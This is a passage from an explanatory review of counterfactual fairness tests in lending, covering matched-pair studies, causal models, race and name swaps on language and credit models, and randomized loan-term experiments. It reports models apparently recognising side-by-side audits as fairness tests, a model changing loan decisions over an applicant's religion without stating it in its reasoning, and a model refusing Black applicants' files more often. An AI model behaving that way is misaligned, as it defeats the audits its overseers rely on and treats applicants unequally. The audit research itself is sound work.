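Fairness improved here without reducing accuracy, and the errors fell slightly in both models. Every version was still less accurate for Black applicants. With algorithm 4, the linear model's error was 0.956 for them and 0.774 for white applicants. Matching did less well on approvals. Leaving out race cut the random forest's unfairness from 0.037 to 0.004, but matching then raised it to 0.007, and accuracy fell a little.

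Ghoba and Colaner conclude that even balanced data does not make an algorithm perfectly fair. A simpler explanation is that the remaining unfairness measures how loosely the pairs are matched. Algorithms 2 to 4 do not take race as an input, so they can give two members of a pair different predictions only if their other features differ. These features can differ because the pairs are matched on bands, not exact values. A Black applicant earning $55,000 can be paired with a white applicant earning $105,000, and a model that uses income will predict different rates for them.

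The bands also explain the effect of randomization. If two applicants had identical features and the model ignored race, exchanging their interest rates would only swap two rows of the training data, and the model would learn the same thing. The exchange matters only when the partners differ within a band. A random forest can use these small differences as clues to race, while a linear model mostly cannot. This fits the larger improvement for the forest.

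The measure describes the model's predictions, not the lenders' conduct. A model that predicted 4 percent for everyone would score a perfect zero, however lenders had treated the applicants. Learning about the lenders requires comparing the actual rates within pairs. Ghoba and Colaner found remaining gaps in approvals and rates after matching, and attribute them to race alone. But they had no credit scores, which can differ greatly between two people with the same income band and debt ratio. Elzayn and colleagues report that the median score in the confidential records was 678 for Black applicants and 739 for white applicants.

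### Matching compared with a causal model

Matching holds the recorded features fixed and changes race, so it estimates a version of the direct gap. It cannot estimate the total gap, because it never lets income change with race. *Decomposing Discrimination* reports that among applicants for conventional home purchase mortgages in New York in 2022, white applicants had an average income of $204,500 and Black applicants $143,600. Black applicants also borrowed a larger share of the home's value, 86.7 percent against 79.0 percent. The study's causal model treats the whole 7.5-point difference in denial rates as the total effect of race, which includes effects through income and the loan ratios. Matching on these variables would exclude those effects.

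Ghoba and Colaner also match on the loan-to-value ratio and loan type, which are partly loan terms. Suppose a lender steered Black applicants into loans with high ratios and charged everyone more for such loans. Each Black applicant would then be matched with a white applicant who had an equally expensive type of loan, and the pairs would show no gap.

The two methods also differ in how they treat individuals. In the worked example, the causal model kept the woman's unobserved factor (v = 1) and raised her loan from 9 to 10 when it changed her sex. Matching might pair her with a man who has the same income of 30 but a v of −1 and a loan of 8, which suggests that she would have received less as a man. Over many pairs, the differences in v average out and matching also gives a direct gap of 1. Matching can therefore estimate an average gap but not a flip rate, which depends on what would have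 happened to each borrower.

Matching needs no equations. Ghoba and Colaner chose it because the assumptions of a causal model with unobserved factors can introduce bias. Matching also shows where the groups do not overlap, since 22,803 Black applications had no white counterpart and were dropped. A causal flow would have produced an answer for each of them by extrapolating. The drawback of matching is that its result does not cover those applicants, who may have the most unusual finances.

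Unrecorded differences between applicants distort the results of both methods. Suppose a lender ignores race but adds 0.25 points to the rate if the applicant's credit score, which is unrecorded, is below 700. Among applicants with the same recorded features, 60 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of white applicants fall below that score. The matched pairs will show an average gap of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 points. A causal model fitted to the same columns will give the same 0.075 as a direct gap, so both results will wrongly suggest that the lender uses race. The average total gap stays correct, but it does not separate the use of race from the use of credit scores.

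Adding more control variables helps only up to a point. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants using several sets of controls and several kinds of model. All the estimates showed a higher denial rate for Black applicants, but the largest was more than six times the smallest. The smallest came from a machine learning model in which they switched each applicant's recorded race and averaged the change in the predicted chance of denial, which is close to a direct attribute swap. They caution that a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. A long list of controls may capture legitimate reasons for denial, or it may include proxies for race that hide discrimination.

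### Where the price gaps stand

The longest series on mortgage prices comes from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which compared the rates of similarly qualified borrowers in different neighborhoods from 2000 to 2023. The gaps were largest in 2004, when borrowers in neighborhoods with a Black and Hispanic majority paid 0.19 percentage points more on home purchase loans, and 0.23 points more on refinancing, than those in majority-white neighborhoods. On a $200,000 purchase loan, 0.19 points is about $380 a year. The gaps fell sharply in 2023. FHFA's figures compare neighborhoods, so they do not show how lenders treated a Black and a white borrower living on the same street.

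A CFPB report on the 2023 records, summarized by the law firm Orrick (2024), found that median total loan costs, which are charged at the start of the loan, rose more steeply for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian borrowers. Paying more discount points raises these costs and lowers the interest rate, so a shrinking rate gap could partly reflect larger payments up front. A test that swaps race and looks only at the interest rate would miss this, which is a reason to treat the rate and the fees together as loan terms.

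*Women are Left Behind* (Tsouderou and Tüzel, 2024) compares single women with single men, which avoids the problem of couples. In a sample of nearly all conventional American mortgages made and securitized in 2018 and 2019, single women paid higher interest rates and were less likely to refinance when rates fell. The gap was largest in high-income, highly educated neighborhoods, and Tsouderou and Tüzel attribute part of it to differences in math skills and financial literacy. If lenders quote everyone the same opening rate and lower it for customers who bargain, a direct swap that holds financial literacy fixed would show no gap in rates. The total swap would show a gap, which a lender could close by offering everyone the lower rate from the start.

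## Changing only the stated race: language models and credit models

An auditor who can submit applications to a lender's software can swap race or sex without a causal model. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the stated race, and compares the two decisions or interest rates. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them pairs of fictitious résumés that differ only in the name.

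The method suits software well. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can process both versions of a file, so the auditor observes the counterfactual instead of estimating it, as Cook and Kazinnik explain in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025). If G is the program, s and s′ are the two races and x is the rest of the file, the effect of race on this file is:

G(s′, x) − G(s, x)

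A gap that appears when only the stated race changes is a direct gap, because every other entry stays the same. Most recent tests of this kind examine large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let these models make loan decisions on their own.

### Recent models and applicants' names

The newest tests show small gaps or none. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put each of 12 invented credit files under 40 names that signal race and sex. The models rated the files from 1 to 5, approved or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran did the same with job applications and emergency-room cases.

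None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable gap after correction for the number of comparisons. The models approved 56 percent of the credit files, with no detectable difference by name. They rated files with Black names 0.045 points higher than the same files with white names.

Twelve files is a small sample, and the ranking test for loans could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 places or more. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the presentation of the files mattered. When they gave a model the same file under four names side by side, it ranked all four equally every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They never volunteered this about a file shown alone. Equal ranks in a side-by-side test are therefore poor evidence of equal treatment, although the models also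 gave equal ranks to files that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood.

The credit files came from a benchmark that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentFairBench*, which asks for a price tier as well as a decision and so covers one of the loan terms. Morla and colleagues also corrected an error in how auditors measure noise. Suppose an auditor scores one file under six names and compares the spread between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between two runs of an identical file. Even if names have no effect, the spread will be about 2.25 times as large on average, because the range of six random scores is usually wider than the gap between two. Their early draft had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. After the correction, the only consistent differences between groups were small ones in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest.

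Other recent studies had similar results. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name and found no racial gap in approvals. In hiring, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that only one of 14 models favored white names.

Where gaps appear, they often favor women and minorities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often. These figures cover only the gaps that the models mostly left out of their written reasoning. In one pair of files, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision.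 The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one answer and a minor drawback in the other, and did not mention religion as a reason in either.

### The 2024 mortgage experiment

Older language models treated Black applicants worse. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA records. Because the public records omit credit scores, the researchers gave each application three scores in turn (640, 715 and 790) and listed the applicant as Black or white at each score, making 6,000 versions in all. In April 2024, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and which of 15 interest rates, from 3 to 10 percent, to offer.

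They then repeated the test with names or cities in place of a stated race, and with two instructions meant to reduce bias. One told the model to "use no bias," and the other told it to comply with fair lending law. These are the gaps between Black and white applicants with otherwise identical files, in percentage points:

| What signals race | Approval | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | −8.5 | +0.35 |
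| Stated race, told to comply with the law | about −2.6 | about +0.25 |
| Stated race, told to "use no bias" | about 0 | +0.14 |
| Name | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City with many or few Black residents | −0.3 (not significant) | +0.06 |

Bowen and colleagues varied the credit score as well as the stated race, so they could express the effect of race in credit-score points. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the approval gap of 8.5 percentage points was equivalent to about 120 points of credit score. The gap in interest rates was equivalent to about 30 points of credit score. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. That rate gap adds about $35,000 in interest to an average loan over 30 years.

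Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also offered Black applicants higher rates. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to answer, responding only 74 percent of the time when the file described the applicant as Black, compared with nearly 100 percent for white applicants. An approval gap does not count these refusals, even though a lender that declined to process a quarter of Black applicants' files would be treating them very differently from white applicants.

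Telling the model to use no bias, without telling it to ignore race, removed the approval gap and about 60 percent of the rate gap. The rate gap narrowed because average rates fell more for Black applicants (0.32 points) than for white applicants (0.11 points).

The newer models may be fairer, but the tests also differ. Vohra and Ravikiran signaled race only through names, and in the 2024 experiment names produced less than a third of the gap that a stated race did. Stating race in an underwriting file is also unrealistic, but Bowen and colleagues included it because it should be easy for a model to ignore.

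### Neighborhoods instead of names

A model that is unaffected by applicants' names may still be affected by where they want to live. *Hidden in the Reasons* tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The auditors submitted each application once as recorded and once with the neighborhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

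Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York under Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts gave the percentage of minority residents, so this test came close to stating race. The prompts also contained no credit score, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in denials, but its reasons for denial differed by neighborhood. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave the uninformative reason "Other" for 51 percent of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 8 percent of the white-neighborhood ones. A model specialized for finance cited poor credit history more often for minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained nothing about credit history.

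In this audit, the instructions worked unevenly. The most explicit one, that neighborhood demographics must not influence the decision, cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen 2.5's from 4.1 to 4.6. An instruction to act as a fair lending examiner raised Llama's gap to 14.1. All four models are much smaller than those major AI companies sell. The auditors also placed the instructions in a chat format that the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions' effect.

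### A model that never sees race

Most credit models are not language models, and many leave out race and sex. Changing the stated race then doesn't change the model's inputs, so G(s′, x) and G(s, x) both equal G(x), and their difference is zero for every applicant. An auditor would get the same result from a fair model and from one that had learned to reject everyone in a Black neighborhood.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, showed that a lending model can reproduce discrimination even when it isn't given applicants' ethnicity. He took about 2.07 million mortgage applications from 2018 and altered the recorded decisions to simulate bias against Hispanic applicants. He then trained a standard machine learning model on the altered decisions, using underwriting variables and property details. The model reproduced the bias because these variables are correlated with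 ethnicity. Two applicants who differed only in ethnicity would still get identical predictions, so a test that changes only ethnicity would not detect the bias.

Tenev also tested flipping ethnicity as a remedy. The analyst trains a model with ethnicity included, runs each file as Hispanic and as non-Hispanic, and combines the two predictions. Suppose a file has a 50 percent chance of approval as Hispanic and 80 percent as non-Hispanic. About 7 percent of the applicants in Tenev's data are Hispanic, so an average weighted by group share gives 78 percent. Taking the more favorable prediction, a method Tenev introduced, gives 80 percent. With either method, the file gets the same prediction whatever the applicant's ethnicity.

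These remedies work only against bias that depends on ethnicity itself. If loan officers had instead rejected everyone from certain neighborhoods because Hispanic people live there, a model that knew the neighborhood would make the same prediction whichever ethnicity was stated, and combining the two predictions would leave the bias in place. Tenev found that his results were sensitive to whether the bias worked through such a proxy.

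### Comparing matched applicants and the model's reasons

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, a paper from May 2026, rejects changing only the stated race for similar reasons. Changing race while keeping the zip code can describe a kind of person who is very rare in the real population. Instead, the paper pairs each applicant with a real one from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. It chooses the financial features by judgment, leaving out likely proxies for race such as census tract.

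It then compares how the model arrived at its prediction for each member of the pair. It uses integrated gradients, a method that takes the difference between an applicant's score and an average applicant's score and divides it among the features. In a linear model, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The paper rescales the shares so that only their proportions and signs matter, then measures how far apart the two sets are, from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite ones. It labels a pair with the same prediction but different reasons "hidden bias."

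The paper tested ordinary neural networks, five existing fairness methods and a network trained to keep this score low. The table compares the ordinary network with the one trained for consistency:

| Dataset | Score, ordinary | Score, consistent | Hidden bias, ordinary | Hidden bias, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10,000 records | 0.29 | 0.28 | 39% | 30% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loans | 0.56 | 0.21 | 68% | 17% |
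| Adult Income, 48,842 people | 0.48 | 0.08 | 68% | 1% |
| Mortgages, 2024 HMDA records | 0.36 | 0.16 | 51% | 1% |

For mortgages, the paper's text gives the improved score as 0.26 instead of 0.16. On German Credit, three methods that target equal outcomes put about 90 percent of borrowers in the hidden-bias category, more than the ordinary network did.

The score can indicate different reasons for two applicants even when the model applies the same rule to both. Suppose a model uses only income and gives it the same weight for everyone. If one applicant earns slightly more than average and her match slightly less, income counts a little in her favor and a little against her match. Rescaling turns these small effects into full-strength opposites, so the pair scores 1. Many applicants are close to average, so some of the reported hidden bias may come from the rescaling.

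On the German Credit file, training for consistent reasons, without any fairness constraint on outcomes, probably produced a model that approves everyone. The paper reports that this version had no gap in error rates between the sexes and an accuracy score (F1) of 0.8235. A model that calls every loan good would get the same two figures, because 70 percent of the loans in the file are good. The paper instead suggests that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes. The file's faulty sex column also undermines any comparison between the sexes.

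Matching on the recorded outcome creates a further problem for mortgages, because public records show lenders' decisions but not whether borrowers repaid. If a lender turned down a creditworthy Black applicant, her match would be a white applicant who was also turned down. A model that copied the lender would reject both, and its treatment of the pair would look fair.

### The same person, but white

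All of these tests, including the matched pairs, assume that an applicant's race or sex can differ while the traits that matter stay the same. Some statisticians and legal scholars think this assumption makes no sense.

The statistician Paul Holland gave an early version of the objection in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He argued that a cause must be something the same person could have either received or not. A student could have studied for an exam or not, so studying can be a cause of her grade. Being a woman is an attribute that no experiment could have assigned to her, so in his view it cannot be a cause. He summed this up as "no causation without manipulation." By this standard, the phrase "what she would have borrowed as a man" has no definite meaning.

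The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the difficulty is conceptual as well as practical. Her article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, takes its title from a comedy sketch in which Murphy disguises himself as a white man and a bank simply gives him money. The sketch treats race as an outward feature that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann instead thinks race is a social position, made up largely of how institutions and other people treat those they assign to it.

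A Black applicant might have a small down payment and grandparents who could not get a mortgage because banks refused to lend in their neighborhood. If the analyst changes the applicant's race to white but keeps these facts, the "white" version has a past that few white people have. If the analyst lets these facts change too, the comparison is with a different applicant. Race itself doesn't determine which facts to hold fixed, so the analyst has to decide which facts a lender may fairly count, even though the test was supposed to answer that question.

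Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). The arrow from sex to covariates (S → X) implies that sex is separate from its consequences, and that an analyst could remove the arrow without changing what sex means. They deny this. They argue that the expectation that women will look after children, for example, is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society rather than a separate effect of being one. Suppose a lender charges more to applicants who have taken career breaks. The direct gap, which holds career breaks fixed, would show no discrimination. On their view, penalizing career breaks could be a way of treating people badly as women, and no calculation with the graph can settle whether it is.

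### Changing what the lender perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose getting around Holland's problem by studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of the applicant's race. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the race a loan officer reads on a form. Greiner and Rubin hold fixed anything settled before the officer first perceives the applicant's race, and treat anything later as a possible effect of that perception.

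This interpretation fits the altered file, since an auditor can mark the same file white, and the difference in the rate is an effect of the mark. It also fits name swaps, although Morla and colleagues describe theirs as a change in perceived demographics, not in a protected attribute within a causal graph, and do not claim to test counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. Names also suggest social class, so a gap between names shows the effect of everything associated with the name. The same is true to some extent of a stated race, since a model might raise the rate because of what it infers about the applicant's wealth.

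The direct gap estimated from loan records can have the same meaning, provided the lender knew the borrower's sex and her covariates were settled before the lender knew it. In the earlier worked example, the gap would then mean that a woman with an income of 30 would have received 1 more if the bank had taken her for a man.

The total gap of 2.2 does not fit this account. It includes the 1.2 she would have gained from a man's income of 36, and a loan officer's impression of her when she applies cannot raise a salary her employer has already set. An analyst could try to recover the 1.2 by asking how her employers, and before them her teachers, would have treated someone they took for a man. Each of those is a separate swap with its own decision-maker and date, and a bank has no records of them. The average total gap remains useful as the difference between men's and women's average loans,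 but it no longer measures how much more this woman would have borrowed.

Greiner and Rubin's proposal leaves Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection largely unanswered. It defines an effect that an auditor can measure, but a lender that penalizes career breaks without knowing anyone's sex would show no effect. Likewise, a credit model that never receives race gives the auditor no perceived race to change. Flipping race alone correctly shows zero effect, but it doesn't show whether the model uses proxies for race.

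### After the decision

None of these swaps shows whether the borrower would have repaid. If a model offers an applicant 5.35 percent when marked Black and 5 percent when marked white, the swap measures the difference in price. It doesn't show whether the higher rate would have caused a default, or whether Black and white borrowers with files like this one repay equally often.

To study repayment, Bowen and colleagues matched a separate sample of 1,000 real loans from 2022 to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. In conference slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that Black borrowers became delinquent 1.1 percentage points more often than others. This difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few loans the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher.

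They also asked the language model to price these loans using each borrower's real credit score. When the model wasn't given the borrower's race, its rates for Black borrowers were 0.06 percentage points higher after adjustment for credit score and the two debt ratios, a gap that could also be due to chance. When race was included, the gap was 0.43 points. If Black borrowers with the same scores and ratios repay equally often, the extra charge has no basis in risk. But the repayment records come from loans at rates set by real lenders, so they don't show how often borrowers would repay at the model's rates.

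## Randomised loan offers: what changing the terms does

A lender can learn how people repay on different terms by assigning the terms at random. This removes hidden confounding, because when a random draw sets the interest rate, borrowers with high and low rates otherwise differ only by chance. Such an experiment measures the effect of a different rate on repayment, which the term swap can only predict.

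But people can turn down a loan. If a lender mails out offers at random rates, a high rate may drive away careful borrowers who can get a better deal elsewhere. Those who accept a high rate may default more often than those who accept a low one, even if the rate itself doesn't affect anyone's repayment.

### Letters from a South African lender

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They worked with a South African company that made small, expensive loans to the working poor. The median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), and most loans ran for four months. Three quarters of the clients normally paid 11.75 percent interest a month.

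In 2003, the company sent letters to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a loan at a random rate between 3.25 percent a month and the client's normal rate. Of these clients, 5,028 applied and the company approved 4,348. Loan officers chose the maximum loan size as if the client were paying the normal rate.

Only then did the company's software reveal the final rate. For 41 percent of borrowers it was lower than the rate in the letter, and for the rest it was the same. This allows two comparisons:

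- **The effect of price.** Some borrowers accepted a high rate and paid it, while others accepted a high rate and then paid a low one. The same offer attracted both groups, so a difference in repayment comes from the price.
- **The effect of selection.** Some borrowers accepted a high rate but paid a low one, while others accepted a low rate and paid it. Both groups paid low rates, so a difference in repayment comes from who accepted each offer.

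The method works only if nobody knew about the lower rate in advance. Consistent with this, the final rate had no detectable connection with who applied or whom the company approved. Only about 3 percent of borrowers who got a lower rate changed the size of their loan.

Across all borrowers, both effects were small and uncertain. An extra percentage point a month on the final rate raised the share of months in arrears by 0.6 points, from an average of 22 percent, a marginally significant effect. An extra point on the rate in the letter raised it by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

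The largest effect came from the company's promise to a random 47 percent of borrowers that they could keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The promise did not change what they owed on the current loan, but it reduced default by 13 to 21 percent, depending on the measure. If a lender made such promises mostly to men, an analyst whose data listed only the amount, duration and price of each loan could mistake the promises' effect on repayment for a difference between the sexes.

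### Men paid late because of price, women because of selection

An earlier version of *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) gives the results separately for 2,215 men and 2,133 women. The table gives the share of loans in collection, which usually meant at least three months of missed payments. A high rate is one above the median for the borrower's risk category.

| Rate in the letter | Rate paid | Women in collection | Men in collection |
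|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10.7% | 16.8% |
| High | Low | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Low | Low | 8.2% | 12.0% |

Among men, paying the lower rate reduced collections by 4.2 points, and the rate in the letter made little difference. Among women, paying the lower rate did not help, but those who had accepted a high rate in the letter did 3.9 points worse than those who had accepted a low one.

Neither gap quite reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. The evidence on price is stronger for the share of months in arrears, which fell from 26.4 to 21.3 percent for men but only from 22.1 to 20.9 percent for women. In a regression that uses the exact rates, an extra percentage point of monthly interest raised men's share by 1.4 points and lowered women's by 0.1. The difference between the two estimates is about twice its standard error, which is only modest evidence because the study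 compared the sexes on several measures and three kinds of rate.

Karlan and Zinman warn that something other than sex could explain the pattern, although the selection effect among women remained after they controlled for income, age, education and other characteristics. The 2009 article puts the results by sex in an online appendix.

If the company had charged every borrower the random rate it mailed them, the data would contain only the top and bottom rows of the table. Women's collection rate would have been 10.7 percent at high interest rates and 8.2 percent at low ones, and an analyst would probably have concluded that the high rates made them default. The middle row suggests that a lower rate would not have improved repayment among the women who accepted high rates.

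The same problem can affect the term swap even when a bank has recorded everything it used to set the terms, because the bank does not record why some customers turned down a loan. If borrowers with safer finances are quicker to refuse an expensive loan, those who accept one will be riskier than their files indicate. The South African results suggest that these refusals can distort the estimated effect of price, and that the distortion can differ between men and women.

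Like the acceptance test on mortgages, a repayment test can miss an overcharge. If the company had charged women two percentage points a month more than comparable men, these estimates imply that the women would have repaid about as often at the men's rate, so the test would detect no harm. But a woman who owed 1,000 rand would have paid 20 rand more in interest that month because of her sex.

### A credit card in Mexico

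A later experiment changed the terms for people who already had a loan, so the new terms could not affect who chose to borrow. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) studies 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card for people with little or no credit history. From 2007 to 2009, the bank randomly assigned each cardholder an interest rate of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent a year and a minimum monthly payment of 5 or 10 percent of the balance. The new rate applied to existing debt as well as new purchases.

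Over 26 months, 19 percent of cardholders with the 45 percent interest rate and the 5 percent minimum payment defaulted. Cutting the rate to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points. Mexican regulators had predicted a fall of 8.6 points after 18 months, but the actual fall was about 1 point. Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over the same 18 months.

Castellanos and colleagues suggest that the loan terms had small effects because they changed borrowers' cash flow so little. They estimate that taking 1,000 pesos from a borrower over 18 months raises default risk by 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points, whether the cause is a higher rate, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. The average cardholder earned about 10,000 pesos a month. Overcharging 1,000 borrowers by 1,000 pesos each would therefore cause only about four or five extra defaults.

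The effect also depended on how long people had held the card. Among those who had held it for 6 to 11 months, 36 percent defaulted at the 45 percent rate, and cutting the rate did not change this. Among those who had held it for more than two years, 18 percent defaulted, and the lower rate reduced defaults. The difference remained after Castellanos and colleagues allowed the effect of the rate to vary with sex, age and earnings. In a bank where most female customers were new and most male customers were not, a cheaper loan could appear to help men and not women because of how long they had been customers, not because of their sex.

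The opposite was true in South Africa, where the price had less effect on people who had borrowed many times before. All of the South African borrowers had already repaid earlier loans, so they may resemble the established Mexican cardholders more than the new ones. A lender cannot safely rely on another lender's estimate of the effect of terms. Castellanos and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent cut in the interest rate reduces default by about 2 percent in their data, while two other studies imply reductions of around 20 percent.

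Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment. By the end of 2014, more than five years after the experiment ended, default was about 1 point lower among the people who had faced the higher minimum, possibly because they had built up less debt. A fairness test based on repayment would therefore have counted the higher minimum as a harm in 2009 and as a benefit in 2014.

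Loan terms can also change what counts as default. The bank recorded a default when a customer paid less than the minimum for three months in a row. A woman who pays 7 percent of her balance every month is therefore in good standing with a 5 percent minimum but in default with a 10 percent minimum. Before the experiment, 73 percent of cardholders paid less than 10 percent of what they owed. A term swap that compared the two minimums would mix a change in behaviour with a change in which payments count as default.

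### Why an experiment cannot find the flip rate

A lender that sets loan terms at random can measure how the terms change a group's repayment rate. If it randomises within each sex, it can measure the effect separately for men and women. But it cannot tell which individuals would have defaulted instead of repaying under different terms, because each person receives only one set of terms.

In the earlier worked example, a woman had a repayment probability of 0.77 on her own loan of 9 and 0.68 on the loan of 11.2 she would have received under the total swap. If a bank randomly gave one of these two loans to each of many women like her, 769 of every 1,000 given the loan of 9 would repay it, compared with 681 of every 1,000 given the loan of 11.2. The difference is about 9 percentage points.

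Let b be the number who would repay the smaller loan but default on the larger one, and let c be the number who would default on the smaller loan but repay the larger one. The number who would repay both is 769 − b, and it is also 681 − c. It follows that:

b − c = 88

The experiment determines the difference b − c, which is 88, but not b or c separately. Since c cannot be less than zero, b is at least 88. Since 319 women would default on the larger loan, b is at most 319. The flip rate is b as a share of the 769 women who repay the smaller loan, so it lies between 88/769 and 319/769, or 11 and 41 percent.

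These are three of the possibilities, all of which would produce the same experimental results:

| Number of women out of 1,000 | Same luck on both loans | Fresh luck on each loan | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay both loans | 681 | 524 | 450 |
| Repay only the smaller loan | 88 | 245 | 319 |
| Repay only the larger loan | 0 | 157 | 231 |
| Repay neither | 231 | 74 | 0 |
| **Flip rate among those who repay the smaller loan** | **11%** | **32%** | **41%** |
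| **Flip rate among those who default on the smaller loan** | **0%** | **68%** | **100%** |

In general, if the repayment rate is p on the actual terms and q on the swapped terms, the limits for people who repaid are:

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

The right-hand column is extreme, but some women could plausibly repay only the larger loan. One woman might use 11.2 to buy a reliable van and earn enough from deliveries to repay the loan. With 9, she might buy an older van that breaks down after a month.

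The range remains even with a very large sample. In Mexico, default was 19 percent at the highest interest rate and 16.5 percent at the lowest, so the share of defaulters who would have repaid at the lowest rate could be anywhere from 13 to 100 percent. Among the newest cardholders, where the average effect was zero, the range was 0 to 100 percent. If the share in that group were 100 percent, an equal number of people who repaid at the highest rate would have defaulted at the lowest. That is hard to believe, but the experiment does not rule it out.

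Splitting the sample can narrow the range. Suppose half of the 1,000 women are self-employed and half are employees. Among the self-employed, 385 repay the smaller loan and 410 repay the larger one. Among the employees, 384 repay the smaller loan and 271 repay the larger one. The totals are still 769 and 681, but now at least 113 employees repay only the smaller loan. The lowest possible flip rate rises from 11 to 15 percent, while the upper limit stays at 41 percent.

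Lending the same woman 9 one year and 11.2 the next would not solve the problem, because she might keep her job in the first year and lose it in the second, and the first loan might change her finances.

Majumdar and colleagues get a single flip rate by keeping each borrower's noise value for repayment fixed. In their kind of network, the outcome can only move in one direction as this value rises. So if two women have the same file and the same loan, and the one with worse luck repays, the one with better luck must repay too. A change of terms can then turn some such women from repayment to default, or some from default to repayment, but not both. The "same luck" column of the table shows this case and has the lowest flip rate.

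The published flip rates, such as 2.46 percent of defaulting men in Home Credit, are therefore minimums. The true rates could be much higher, even if the network has estimated every repayment probability correctly.

### A trial of the swapped terms

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a bank could check their method with "small-scale interventional studies on subpopulations." They give no design, but the bank could proceed as follows:

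1. Approve applicants as usual and record the terms each would normally receive.
2. Use the causal model to calculate the terms each would have received as a member of the other sex.
3. Give a random half of the applicants their normal terms and the other half their swapped terms.
4. Compare the difference in repayment between the halves with the model's prediction, separately for men and women.

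Such a trial would reveal hidden confounding between terms and repayment. In the earlier example, a random draw would give long and short loans to equal shares of the borrowers with unstable jobs, so the apparent risk of long loans would disappear.

The trial would not test the first half of the method, which estimates the terms a woman would have received as a man. Suppose the model estimates that the bank would have lent a woman 11.2 if she were a man, when the true figure is 10. The trial would correctly measure how women repay loans of 11.2, but the result would no longer be evidence about the bank's treatment of women. If the bank's software sets the terms, the bank can check the estimate by rerunning the same application with only the applicant's sex changed.

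The trial also has to deal with people who refuse the terms. If the bank offers men smaller loans and some go to a competitor, the men who remain may be more or less likely to repay than those who left. The South African lender avoided this problem by revealing the final rate only after the client had accepted. That works for lowering the rate, but a bank could hardly shrink a loan after the client had accepted it.

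Whether a small trial is enough depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the repayment rate from p to q at the usual 5 percent significance level, each half of the trial needs about this many borrowers:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Predicted change in the repayment rate | Borrowers needed in each half |
|---|---|
| Worked example, women on men's terms: 76.9% to 68.1% | 400 |
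| German Credit, men on women's terms: 73.9% to 76.4% | 4,700 |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms, if 8% default: 92.0% to 92.15% | 510,000 |

The last trial would need more than a million men, about seven times as many people as the whole Mexican experiment. A small trial could show that a model is badly wrong, for example if the model predicts a 9-point fall and repayment does not change, but it could not confirm an effect as small as the one estimated for Home Credit. Even if the average matched the prediction, the flip rate would still be uncertain.

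Majumdar and colleagues' conference paper reports no trial that set each borrower's terms by estimating what they would have received as a member of the other sex. The South African and Mexican lenders came close, because they gave real borrowers random terms, but both chose those terms from a fixed range of rates or payments.

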